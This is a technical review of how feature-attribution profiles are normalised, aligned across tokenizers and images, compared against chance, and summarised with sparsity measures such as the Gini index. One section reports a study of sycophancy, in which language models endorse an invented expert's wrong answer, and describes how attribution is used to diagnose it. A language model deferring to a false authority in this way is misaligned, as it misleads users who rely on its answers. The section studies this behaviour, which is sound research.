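Min-max scaling keeps the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but it loses the position of zero. In f3, the irrelevant x4 gets 0.40 and the influential x2 gets 0. Scaling also sets the top score in every profile to 1, so the top scores of 0.4 in f1 and 0.7 in f2 become identical. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before scaling because gradient maps have signs and Grad-CAM maps don't. That puts x4 back at zero, but only because the smallest absolute score in f3 is exactly zero. In f1, x3 has the smallest score, 0.1, and scaling turns it into 0 even though removing x3 lowers the output.

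Z-scoring shifts the average score to zero. In f3, this makes x4 look like mild evidence against the output and makes x1 and x2 look equally strong.

Another weakness of rules that depend on the largest score is that a maximum varies a lot from sample to sample and, for normally distributed scores, keeps growing as the number of scores increases. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes this weakness for tests that randomise a network's weights and measure how much its attributions change. The largest of 49 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.2 on average, and the largest of 50,000 is about 4.2. If two maps contained only noise, dividing by the maximum would make a typical score in a 224 × 224 map about half as large as one in a 7 × 7 map. The paper accepts this rule for displaying maps but not for measuring distances between models.

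Softmax doesn't remove differences of scale. It turns f2's score of 0.7 for x3 into 0.38. If the same model's output were in units ten times smaller, the score would be 7 and softmax would turn it into 0.99, so a difference in units would look like a difference in concentration.

Ranks are unaffected by units, outliers or any other change that preserves the order of the scores, so they are useful for comparing how two models order features. But they discard the size of the differences between scores, so the profiles (0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0.00) and (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) have the same ranks. In an image where thousands of pixels have scores near zero, most of the ranking may also be noise.

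### Dropping the signs

A model with the formula 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 has the same absolute profile as f3. If x2 records a normal blood test, that result lowers the disease score in f3 but raises it in the other model. Without the signs, the two models appear to use the test in the same way.

A method can also seem accurate only because nobody checks its signs. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a convolutional network by hand so that they knew which pixels mattered. The network counts the pixels of several colours and picks the most common one. Pixels of the chosen colour raise its probability, and pixels of the rival colours lower it. They scored attribution methods by F1, which combines the share of attribution on the right pixels with the share of those pixels that the method finds, and set a pass mark of 0.5. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley scores,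 passed when they ignored signs. It failed on both positive and negative evidence when they scored each separately, because it gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

This result can also support dropping the signs. If a method finds the relevant features but gets their direction wrong, its absolute scores are the more reliable part of its output. They then indicate only that a feature matters, not which answer it favours. Scaling positive and negative scores separately keeps their direction but loses their relative size. If each side of f3's profile is divided by its own largest absolute score, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets −1, although their effects are 3 and −2.

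Another option is to keep only the positive scores. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) does this to compare signed methods with class activation maps, which have no negative values. But for class activation maps on transformers, it takes absolute values, because the maps would otherwise often be empty. A bright region in a transformer's map may therefore contain evidence against the class, unlike one in a convolutional network's map.

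How a study handles negative scores can change what it finds. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. It draws on experiments in which people look at a picture while hearing a sentence, and tests whether CLIP's attributions predict which objects they look at before the sentence mentions them. With negative scores set to zero, all four CLIP models showed the effect. With every score shifted so that the lowest became zero, three did, and with softmax only two did. The paper concludes that negative scores were unreliable or uninformative for this task. That may be right, but the fact that a rule gives the most positive results is weak evidence for it.

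### Shares between groups of tokens

Some questions concern a part of the prompt and not a single token. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, studied sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user or authority who is wrong. Their prompts contained a multiple-choice question, a short biography of an invented expert, and the expert's claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. The rest was *scaffold*, such as the opening words and the prefix "My answer is". They computed integrated gradients for the model's chosen answer and defined the *authority share index* as

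ASI = Σ_A max(0, aₜ) / [ Σ_A max(0, aₜ) + Σ_C max(0, aₜ) ]

where A is the set of tokens in the biography and claim, and C is the set in the question and its options. An index of 0.5 means that the two groups have equal positive attribution.

They tested five models of about 8 billion parameters, each with six arrangements of the prompt and 855 wrong claims per arrangement. The index was higher for sycophantic responses than for correct, resistant ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, and the difference was significant in 24. The largest gap was 1.74 standard deviations. A similar ratio compares the claim's share with the biography's within the authority text. It was higher in sycophantic responses for four of the five models and the same in both kinds of response for the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

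Part of the gap in the index may come from explaining different targets. In a sycophantic response, the explained answer is the letter that the expert named, and in a resistant response it is a different letter. A statement that A is correct would probably support A more than B, even if the expert sways the model equally in both cases. Explaining the difference between the logits of the claimed and correct letters in every response would remove this problem.

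Group shares also depend on how many tokens each group has. About half of all tokens in the study had negative scores. If scores were pure noise, a prompt with 30 authority tokens and 60 question tokens would have an index of about one third, because the question has twice as many tokens that could score positive. Longer questions lower the index, and a tokenizer that splits the question into more tokens may lower it too.

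Nguyen and colleagues also tried a net version that lets positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the authority tokens score 5 and −4 and the question tokens score 2 and −2.5. The positive-only index is 5/7, or 0.71. The net index is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2, which makes no sense as a share. The net version separated the two kinds of response significantly in 31 of 75 configurations, and the positive-only version did so in 57. The positive-only index is more stable, but it ignores negative scores. If the authority tokens scored 5 and −5, it would still be 0.71, even though their scores sum to zero.

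Leaving out the scaffold matters when comparing models. The first token of the prompt had the highest score in 37.4 per cent of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in only 0.1 per cent from Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct. In one Qwen3-8B response, the opening "The" scored three times as much as any other token. If the profiles had included the first token, dividing by the total would have shrunk every other score in some models and hardly changed them in others. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) similarly excludes punctuation and formatting marks to reduce noise. Such exclusions are reasonable, but they change every remaining share, so both models need the same exclusion list. The excluded total is also worth reporting, since the excluded tokens could hold most of a model's attribution.

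### Matching tokens to words

Profiles from different tokenizers differ in length, and their entries don't correspond. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ABLE*, align them in two steps. If token t has score aₜ and covers the characters from position sₜ up to but not including eₜ, each of those characters gets an equal part:

score per character = aₜ / (eₜ − sₜ)

The score of a word is the sum over its characters. Suppose that two tokenizers split the word "shadow" at different places:

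| Tokens and scores | Score per character | Word score |
|---|---|---|
| sh 0.2, adow 0.4 | 0.1 for all six letters | 0.6 |
| shad 0.5, ow 0.1 | 0.125 for four letters, 0.05 for two | 0.6 |

The letters' scores differ between the two models, but the word's score is the same. When every token lies inside one word, the character step makes no difference, because the word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The step matters only for a token that crosses from one word into the next, where the method has to assume that the token's score is spread evenly.

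Unlike other ways of combining token scores, summing preserves their total. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives each word the maximum of its tokens' scores. This is harmless in its own experiments because the baseline methods share one tokenizer, but in the example above the word would score 0.4 for one model and 0.5 for the other. A tokenizer that left the word whole might give it 0.6. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score each sentence. If two models give a sentence the same total, the average is lower for the model whose tokenizer splits it into more tokens.

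It is also safer to add the signed scores within each word before taking absolute values, if absolute values are taken at all. If one model splits a word into two tokens that score 0.5 and −0.3, and another keeps it as one token that scores 0.2, the signed totals are the same. Taking absolute values before adding would give the first model a total of 0.8, and the second would then seem to rely on the word far less.

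### The leading space

Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so that " shadow" is one token of seven characters. Wang and colleagues credit the score of any whitespace to the preceding word, so that no attribution goes missing. Together, these two conventions move part of a word's score to its neighbour. Take the phrase "faint shadow seen", with the tokens "faint", " shadow" and " seen" scoring 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2:

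| Word | Token score | Score after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| faint | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.20 |
| shadow | 0.7 | 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.64 |
| seen | 0.2 | 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.16 |

The total is still 1, but "faint" now has twice its original score. If another model's tokenizer left the spaces out of its tokens' spans, the same three scores would not change. The two models would then seem to differ when they did not, and the first model's profile would seem less concentrated.

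A word of n letters that forms a single token loses 1/(n + 1) of its score in this way. "Shadow" loses a seventh, "not" a quarter and "no" a third, so the loss is largest for short words, including those that can reverse a sentence's meaning. The loss can still differ between two tokenizers with the same spacing convention. If "shadow" is split into " sh" and "adow", it loses a third of the first token's 0.2, or 0.07. If it is split into " shad" and "ow", it loses a fifth of the first token's 0.5, or 0.10.

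Whether the leak occurs depends on the character span that the software reports. Removing the leading space from a token's span before spreading its score would prevent the leak. Tokens that are only a space need their own rule. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) found that a leading space can make the first token of a word in Llama-2 and Phi-2 decode to an empty string. The formula divides by zero if that token's span is empty, and it gives the whole score to the wrong word if the span is only the space.

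Word probabilities have a similar problem. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) shows that multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens can give word probabilities that add up to more than 1. The next token's leading space marks the end of a word, so the usual calculation includes the probability of that ending in the following word's probability.

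Instead of spreading scores, one can compare them over segments of text that start and end at token boundaries in every tokenizer. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) divides a text into the shortest such segments. If one tokenizer produces "sh", "ad" and "ow" and another produces "shad" and "ow", the segments are "shad" and "ow". Each segment's score is the sum of the scores of whole tokens, so this method requires no assumption about how a score is distributed within a token. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the same idea for internal activations and keeps only the byte positions where both tokenizers have a boundary. The drawback is that adding a model to the comparison can change all the segments.

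Methods that perturb the input can avoid alignment. For example, deleting the word "shadow" from both models' prompts gives each model one score for that word, however its tokenizer splits it.

### Image maps of different resolution

Image profiles raise the same issue when a coarse map is compared with a fine one. The usual solution is to enlarge the coarse map, but Zhang and colleagues found with Grad-CAM that this blurs the map and puts attribution on pixels that don't matter. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* resamples activation grids to a common resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new points with weighted averages of their neighbours. Interpolation makes the maps the same size but can't recover detail missing from the coarse map.

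LIME copies a region's score to every pixel in the region, which changes each region's share of the total. Suppose a region of 100 pixels scores 0.6 and a region of 900 pixels scores 0.4. After copying, their totals are 60 and 360, and the smaller region's share falls from 60 per cent to 14. Dividing each region's score by its number of pixels, as ABLE does with characters, keeps the shares at 60 and 40. It is often better to add up the fine map's signed scores within each cell of the coarse one instead. Both models should also use the same regions, because in tests by Zhang and colleagues, whether LIME passed at the 0.5 mark depended on which program had divided the image.

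### ABLE and its 239 language models

ABLE is the largest test so far of whether aligned profiles carry information about models. Wang and colleagues ran 239 open-weight language models from 24 families, with 0.07 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks. They used gradient times input to score how much each question token contributes to the log-probability of each answer option. Scoring every option, rather than only the one the model prefers, gives all models the same targets. After alignment, each model has about 100,000 scores, one for each combination of word and option.

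They then divided each model's list of scores by its length, √(Σaᵢ²), which generally improved the results. This removes differences in overall scale between models, but options a model is nearly certain of still contribute little to its profile, because their log-probability gradients are small. Finally, they multiplied the list by a random matrix to reduce it to 256 values, which approximately preserves the distances between models.

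The main test was to predict whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. It used 135 pairs of models, with two unrelated pairs for every related one.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.756 | 0.906 |
| Unified Topological Signatures | 0.815 | 0.662 | 0.956 | 0.911 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.721 | 0.586 | 0.861 | 0.891 |
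| PhyloLM | 0.704 | 0.596 | 0.844 | 0.893 |

ABLE is more accurate than its best rival, which summarises the geometry of a model's document representations, but it has a slightly lower AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random related pair above a random unrelated one. ABLE misses more related pairs but wrongly labels fewer unrelated pairs as related. The accuracy gap of 0.052 is small, since each of the five random splits had only 27 test pairs and the gap amounts to between one and two of them. The rival was also designed for a different kind of model, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it.

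The second use was routing, or choosing the model most likely to answer a given question correctly. A router built on ABLE's profiles reached an accuracy of 0.676, against 0.665 for one that learned its model descriptions from the task and 0.605 for always using the best single model. Adding a new model's profile doesn't require recomputing the others.

Other checks suggest that the profiles are fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues split the questions into halves, the distances between models on one half correlated at 0.722 with those on the other. They also blended the weights of Llama-2-7B and two of its fine-tuned versions in 25 proportions, and models with similar weights had similar profiles. The method also recovered likely origins for poorly documented models. For Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B, whose stated base model people had publicly questioned, the closest match was Llama-3-70B-Instruct,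 and a direct comparison of the weights supported this match.

These results are good evidence that aligned profiles contain stable information about a model's identity, but some of that information may come from the tokenizer. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's tokenizer, so related models share any errors that alignment introduces, including the leading-space leak. None of the rival methods predicts relationships from the tokenizer alone, which would have shown how much this matters. The leak can't be the whole explanation, because a variant that deletes whole words separated related from unrelated models similarly well, but that check covered only eight models.

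A profile can identify a model without being faithful. Gradient times input may understate a saturated feature in the same way every time, and a consistent error is as useful for identifying the model as a correct score. Wang and colleagues did not test faithfulness or systematically compare gradient times input with other methods, such as integrated gradients.

A linear model predicted scores on five benchmarks from the profiles alone, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.89. Removing a benchmark's own questions from the profiles changed the correlations by at most 0.024. The test left out one model at a time, so a model's close relatives usually remained in the training data. A profile that identifies a model's family could therefore predict its score from its relatives' scores, whether or not it reflects how well the model reasons. Leaving out whole families would be a harder test.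 The distance between two profiles doesn't indicate which model is better. The 256 projected values can't show which words mattered, or how few, because each one mixes the scores of every word in the 1,200 questions.

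## How much two profiles differ by chance

Once two profiles have the same features and the same scale, researchers usually reduce the comparison to one number. The table gives the common measures for the profiles of f1 and f2, with a for f1's scores and b for f2's:

| Measure | Definition | f1 and f2 | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²) | 0.45 | 0.62 |
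| Pearson correlation | cosine similarity after subtracting each profile's mean | −0.58 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | −0.20 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | share of the two highest-scored features in common | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Σbᵢ ln(bᵢ/aᵢ) | 1.11 | 0.71 |

The divergence applies to non-negative scores that sum to 1. It is 0 for identical profiles and grows as they differ more. The last column averages over all 24 ways of reassigning f2's scores to the four features.

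By cosine similarity, f1 and f2 are less alike than chance. Their cosine looks moderate, but profiles without negative scores can't have a negative cosine, and shuffled scores would give 0.62 on average. Their top-2 overlap is exactly what chance would give. Pearson correlation is clearly negative because the models differ most on x3, while Spearman correlation doesn't account for the size of that gap. The divergence is infinite in the other direction because x1 has a share of 0.2 in f1 and zero in f2.

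The result also depends on whether one correlates across features or across inputs. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) compared several attribution methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Many methods' scores for a given feature correlated strongly across defendants, but their rankings of the features for each defendant agreed much less. Different baselines can produce this pattern. In a linear model, changing the baseline shifts a feature's score by the same amount at every input, so the old and new scores correlate perfectly across inputs, but the ranking of features for each input can change. The study compared methods rather than models, but the same ambiguity affects comparisons of models.

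### Equally accurate models

Suppose the shadow x1 and the hospital's mark x3 always occur together. Then f2 and a model with those two coefficients exchanged, 0.7x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.2x4, give the same answer for every scan, so the data can't distinguish them. Yet their profiles have a Pearson correlation of −0.69, lower than the −0.58 between f1 and f2. A third model, with 0.35 on each of the two features, fits equally well, but its largest score is half as large. The concentration of a profile can therefore also vary between models that perform identically.

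*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a version of this for features that are merely correlated. For any two features in a correlated group, some training runs rank the first higher and others rank the second higher, unless the training procedure always returns the same model or has a built-in preference between features. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any binary classifier there is another that predicts the same labels but has arbitrarily different gradients everywhere except near the decision boundary. Both theorems show that such differences can occur, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

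The usual name for a collection of equally good models is a *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best:

R_ε = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Madsen and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of this set. The simplest way to sample the set is to retrain one architecture with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that gradient-based scores differed between classifiers trained from different seeds on text and medical data.

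Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the sources of this variation in a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) separately and then together. Within each Rashomon set, they took pairs of networks that predicted the same class and measured the overlap between their top features, using cutoffs from the top 5 to the top 25 per cent. On tabular data, varying only the initial weights generally gave less overlap than varying only the data order or dropout, and about as little as varying all three. On images, the sources differed less.

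Two random rankings share, on average, 10 per cent of their top 10 per cent of features, however many features there are. A larger image therefore can't raise the average overlap by itself, although Apicella and colleagues suggest that incidental overlap is more likely on images because the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 photograph contains about 307 values.

Networks with nearly equal accuracy also differed in their predictions. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool of networks was about half a percentage point, but for up to half of the test images, at least two networks in the Rashomon set predicted different classes. An image counts even if only one of as many as 100 networks differs from the rest, so two networks picked at random would differ less often.

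The attribution method can also add noise. *SAM* (2020) reran a method that learns which parts of an image to mask, and found that its maps varied with the random starting mask. They varied more for ordinary classifiers than for ones trained to be robust, so an estimate of the noise from one model may be wrong for another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduces a learned method for language models, reports its benchmark scores for three seeds. The standard deviation was at most 0.031 in nine of the 12 combinations of task and model. But for Llama on a set of difficult science questions, it was 0.43, with a mean of 2.50, and the seed used for the headline result scored 2.99.

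### Differences between kinds of model

The profiles of different kinds of models may differ by more than retraining can explain. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings on 24 tabular datasets, using only inputs for which all five models made the same prediction. The average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 76.8 per cent of the comparisons, the models did not share all of their top three features.

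The paper attributes the gap to the kind of model, but its control for training noise is weak. Pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on all 20 datasets. XGBoost's default settings use every row and column to build each tree, so changing the seed probably had no effect. Part of the gap may also come from the explanation method, since SHAP used different algorithms for the trees and the logistic regression. On five datasets, switching to LIME, which treats both models alike, shrank the gap from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana argues that LIME's linear approximations hide real differences, which is possible, but the experiment can't distinguish that from an effect of the SHAP algorithms.

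Neural networks fit the claim less well. In a further comparison, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, compared with 0.509 between a neural network and either a tree-based or a linear model. Someone who saw only the 0.509 might think the difference in architecture explains the disagreement, but two neural networks disagree almost as much. The paper acknowledges that this result complicates its account.

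### Whether a difference in profiles reflects a difference in behaviour

When two equally accurate models have different top features, they may rely on different information, or the explanation method may have produced the difference. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb tried to tell these cases apart in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026). In metamorphic testing, a tester who doesn't know a program's correct output changes the input and checks whether the output changes as expected.

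Researchers trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices with eight features and the other of wine quality with 11. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15 per cent of the best, a group known as the Rashomon set. This left 16 models for housing, all boosted trees, and 27 for wine, all tree-based. They used SHAP and LIME to explain the models' predictions on 50 test inputs, then shifted individual features and recorded how the predictions changed.

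| Check | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures: top feature moves the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
| Failures among those pairs: each model is more sensitive to its own top feature | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |

The last check is the most relevant to comparisons between models. A pair passes only if both models do, so if each model had an even chance of passing, 75 per cent of pairs would fail. The SHAP results are close to that, and Spieker and colleagues infer that the differences are often artefacts of the explanation method. However, the paper describes the check inconsistently, in one passage as comparing the two models' sensitivity to the same feature and in another as comparing one model's sensitivity to the two features.

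A failure also doesn't prove the profile is wrong. Take the linear model x1 + 2x2 at an input where x1 is 3 above its average and x2 is 1 above. The exact SHAP scores are 3 and 2, so x1 comes first. But shifting x2 moves the output twice as much as shifting x1 by the same amount. SHAP measures how much a feature's distance from its average contributed, while the test measures the effect of a further change. Near-ties, where a tiny difference between two models can change which feature comes first, could also explain many failures.

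Some disagreements do reflect real differences. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined decision policies that behaved identically in their original environment but had different attributions. When the environment changed, their behaviour diverged.

Agreement between profiles needs the same scrutiny as difference. On the wine data, LIME gave nearly all models the same top feature on every input. Spieker and colleagues point out that either this feature may truly dominate, or LIME may make different models look alike.

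### The correlation of 0.93 between language models

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 816 people's answers to a 20-item personality questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to nine other psychological questionnaires. They report an average Pearson correlation of 0.934 and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0475 between different models' attribution vectors, which give the importance of each of the 20 items. They conclude that the models independently arrive at the same strategy.

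A second language model produced these vectors by reading the first one's written reasoning and listing the items the first seemed to rely on. They are not feature attributions in the sense of the methods above, because no one computed a gradient or altered an answer to see whether a prediction changed. The result therefore concerns what the models wrote, as other language models read it. A model may mention an item that had no effect on its prediction, or leave out one that did.

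The average also includes correlations between two annotators' readings of the same text, because it covers every pair of different combinations of reasoning model and annotating model. Those same-text correlations would be high even if the reasoning models had nothing in common.

A shared prior could produce much of the rest. The questionnaire includes the item "You have frequent mood swings", which almost any language model would rate as relevant to anxiety without reading any reasoning. The reasoning models may mention such items, and the annotators may list them, because they sound relevant. Liu and colleagues did not test how far the vectors would change if annotators received a mismatched reasoning text or none at all. Their permutation test concerned the predicted relationships between questionnaires, not these vectors.

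Their comparison with human data is consistent with a shared prior. They fitted a regression to people's real answers and used its weights as a reference for which items matter. Across the 20 items, the language models' vectors correlated at only 0.207 with these weights, far below their agreement with one another. This low figure doesn't show that the vectors are wrong, because regression weights for correlated items are unstable. With the items grouped into five personality factors, the correlation rose to 0.981, but a baseline built only from the similarity of the questions' wording reached 0.787. Wording alone doesn't explain the vectors, since they correlated at only 0.087 with that baseline across items. A shared prior still could, because a language model's prior about personality contains far more than similarity of wording.

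The low divergence adds little evidence that the profiles are similar. Suppose one profile gives ten items a share of 0.055 each and the other ten 0.045, and a second profile swaps those shares. Their correlation is −1, yet their divergence is only 0.02, less than half the reported figure.

### A design with a reference level

A sound comparison needs several seeds per architecture, so that the similarity between architectures has something to be measured against. If variation within each architecture acts like independent noise, the correlation between architectures A and B can't be expected to exceed roughly

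√(r_A · r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the average correlations between two models of the same kind. Thackshanaramana's figures are 0.552 for neural networks and 0.717 for tree-based models, which gives a ceiling of 0.63. The observed 0.509 is below it, so there is some evidence of a difference between the two kinds of model, but most of the shortfall from 1 already exists within them. The vision benchmark's rank correlations have no such ceiling, because it had only one trained network per design.

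The choice of inputs also adds noise. *Split-half reliability* measures this noise by dividing the inputs at random, averaging each model's profile over each half, and correlating the two averages, much as ABLE did with distances between models. If the halves correlate at r, the profile from all the inputs has an estimated reliability of 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.80 gives a reliability of 0.89. A profile can be highly reliable without being faithful to the model. Comparing model A on one half with model B on the other prevents the peculiarities of shared inputs from inflating their similarity.

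Shuffling the scores within a profile shows what value the measure gives by chance, as in the first table. A second control compares one model's profile for an input with the other model's profile for a different input. This shows how much similarity comes from general tendencies, such as favouring the centre of a picture or the mood items in a questionnaire. For the 0.93 study, the equivalent is to give the annotator someone else's reasoning.

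In *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) kept only the parts of each image that one network's attribution map selected, and gave them to another network. With a mask from a vision transformer, a convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 75.9 to 71.9 per cent. They take this as evidence that the architectures detect common features, but the result is hard to interpret because they don't report accuracy for random masks that keep the same amount of the image.

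Intervals should reflect the number of independent inputs and models, not the number of pairs. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, but each model appears in 15 of them. Thackshanaramana reports a 95 per cent interval of 0.257 to 0.265 for the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement. That is about as narrow as it would be if all 93,510 comparisons were independent, but they come from only 24 datasets, and agreement varied more between datasets than within them. Resampling whole datasets would better reflect the uncertainty in a claim about new data. For a claim about one benchmark, the researcher should resample its inputs and keep all the comparisons for an input together.

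The same checks apply to any summary of a profile, including its sparsity. Some summaries are stable even when individual maps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) retrained its image models from several seeds and found that its main correlations between attribution profiles changed little. Retraining large language models is usually too expensive. A study that compares one trained model per architecture can show that those two models have different profiles, but not that their architectures are the reason.

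## Measures of attribution sparsity and what changes them

Attribution sparsity is the degree to which a few features account for most of the total absolute attribution. The profile of f2 is visibly sparser than that of f1, but comparing hundreds of profiles requires a numerical measure, and researchers use several.

### Four measures

All four measures below ignore the sign of each attribution. For a profile with N features, let pᵢ = abs(aᵢ) / Σⱼ abs(aⱼ) be feature i's share of the total absolute attribution, and let p₍ᵣ₎ be the r-th smallest share.

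| Measure | Formula | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of non-zero scores | number of features with aᵢ ≠ 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Top-k mass, k = 1 | sum of the k largest shares | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Top-k mass, k = 2 | the same | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Normalised entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Gini index | 1 − 2 Σᵣ p₍ᵣ₎ (N − r + ½) / N | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A sparser profile has a lower count and entropy but a higher Gini index. Normalised entropy is 1 when all shares are equal and 0 when one feature has the whole attribution. With four features, the Gini weights are 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8 from the smallest share to the largest, so for f1 the weighted sum is 0.375 and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

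A second formula gives the same index and is easier to interpret:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(pᵢ − pⱼ) / 2N

The index is the average gap between the shares of two randomly chosen features, divided by twice the average share. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses this form in the training loss to concentrate a model's attributions on few features. With N features, the index has a maximum of 1 − 1/N, which it reaches when one feature has all the attribution, so the 0.55 of f2 is out of a possible 0.75.

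Counting nonzero scores is of little use for trained networks, because their scores are rarely exactly zero. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) instead measures the share of tokens whose absolute score is at least 0.1. This share depends on the length of the input. If 50 tokens have positive scores that sum to 1, at most ten of them can reach 0.1, and if the scores are all equal, none does. The paper therefore treats a share of zero as a bad sign rather than as extreme sparsity.

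"Sparsity" can also refer to other formulas. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) defines it as the largest score divided by the average score. This ratio is 1.6 for both (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0), although their Gini indices are 0.15 and 0.35.

The Gini index and normalised entropy usually agree, but they can rank two profiles differently. The profile (0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.45) has a Gini index of 0.275 and an entropy of 0.91. A profile with three equal scores and a zero has a Gini index of 0.25 and an entropy of 0.79. The first profile is slightly sparser by the Gini index, but the second is clearly sparser by entropy.

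Such disagreements occur with real images too. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares its own method with IDGI, another variant of integrated gradients. IDGI's maps had a few pixels with extremely high values, and therefore a high Gini index, but the area around those pixels was noisy. The new method's maps had no such peaks and little background noise, and they scored better on entropy. Entropy in that comparison measures how varied the map's brightness levels are, unlike the normalised entropy defined above. A uniform grey map would therefore have an entropy of zero and count as maximally concentrated, whereas under normalised entropy it would count as maximally spread out.

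### The six criteria

The usual argument for the Gini index comes from signal processing, where a sparse signal has most of its energy in a few coefficients. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six criteria. They took the first four from economists' work on wealth inequality and explained all six in terms of wealth. The table applies each criterion to the profile of f2, whose Gini index starts at 0.55.

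| Criterion | Change to the scores | Required effect on sparsity | Example with f2 | New Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | a high score gives part of its lead to a lower one | falls | 0.1 moves from x3 to x2 | 0.45 |
| Scaling | all scores are multiplied by the same number | none | all scores × 10 | 0.55 |
| Rising Tide | the same amount is added to every score | falls | 0.1 added to each | 0.39 |
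| Cloning | every feature gets an identical twin | none | eight features | 0.55 |
| Bill Gates | one score becomes enormous | rises | x3 goes from 0.7 to 7 | 0.72 |
| Babies | a feature with a score of zero joins | rises | five features | 0.64 |

Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The count of zeros met only Scaling and Babies. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the absolute scores with the square root of the sum of their squares, met all but Cloning. Hurley and Rickard concede that the need for Cloning is debatable in some applications, and that either the Gini index or the Hoyer measure will do if the number of coefficients is fixed.

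They tested two formulas based on Shannon entropy, but not the normalised entropy defined above. Normalised entropy also fails Cloning, since giving every feature in f2 a twin raises it from 0.58 to 0.72. Top-k mass with a fixed k fails Robin Hood, because a transfer between two features outside the top k leaves it unchanged.

Some of the six criteria follow from others. Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning implies Babies. The second proof starts with N + 1 copies of a profile that has N features, which by Cloning is as sparse as the original. It then sets one copy to zero and distributes its scores over the other N copies in proportion to their existing scores. This is Robin Hood in reverse, so sparsity rises. Rescaling then gives N copies of the original profile and N zeros, which by Cloning is as sparse as one copy and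 one zero. Accepting those three criteria therefore means accepting that a profile becomes sparser when the input gains a feature that the model ignores.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cited this work when it applied the Gini index to absolute attribution scores. Later papers followed it, and *H-Sets* (2026) still calculates the index "as implemented by" Chalasani and colleagues. Papers also use the index because it needs no threshold or choice of k. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) chose it over Shannon entropy because Gini values already lie between 0 and 1.

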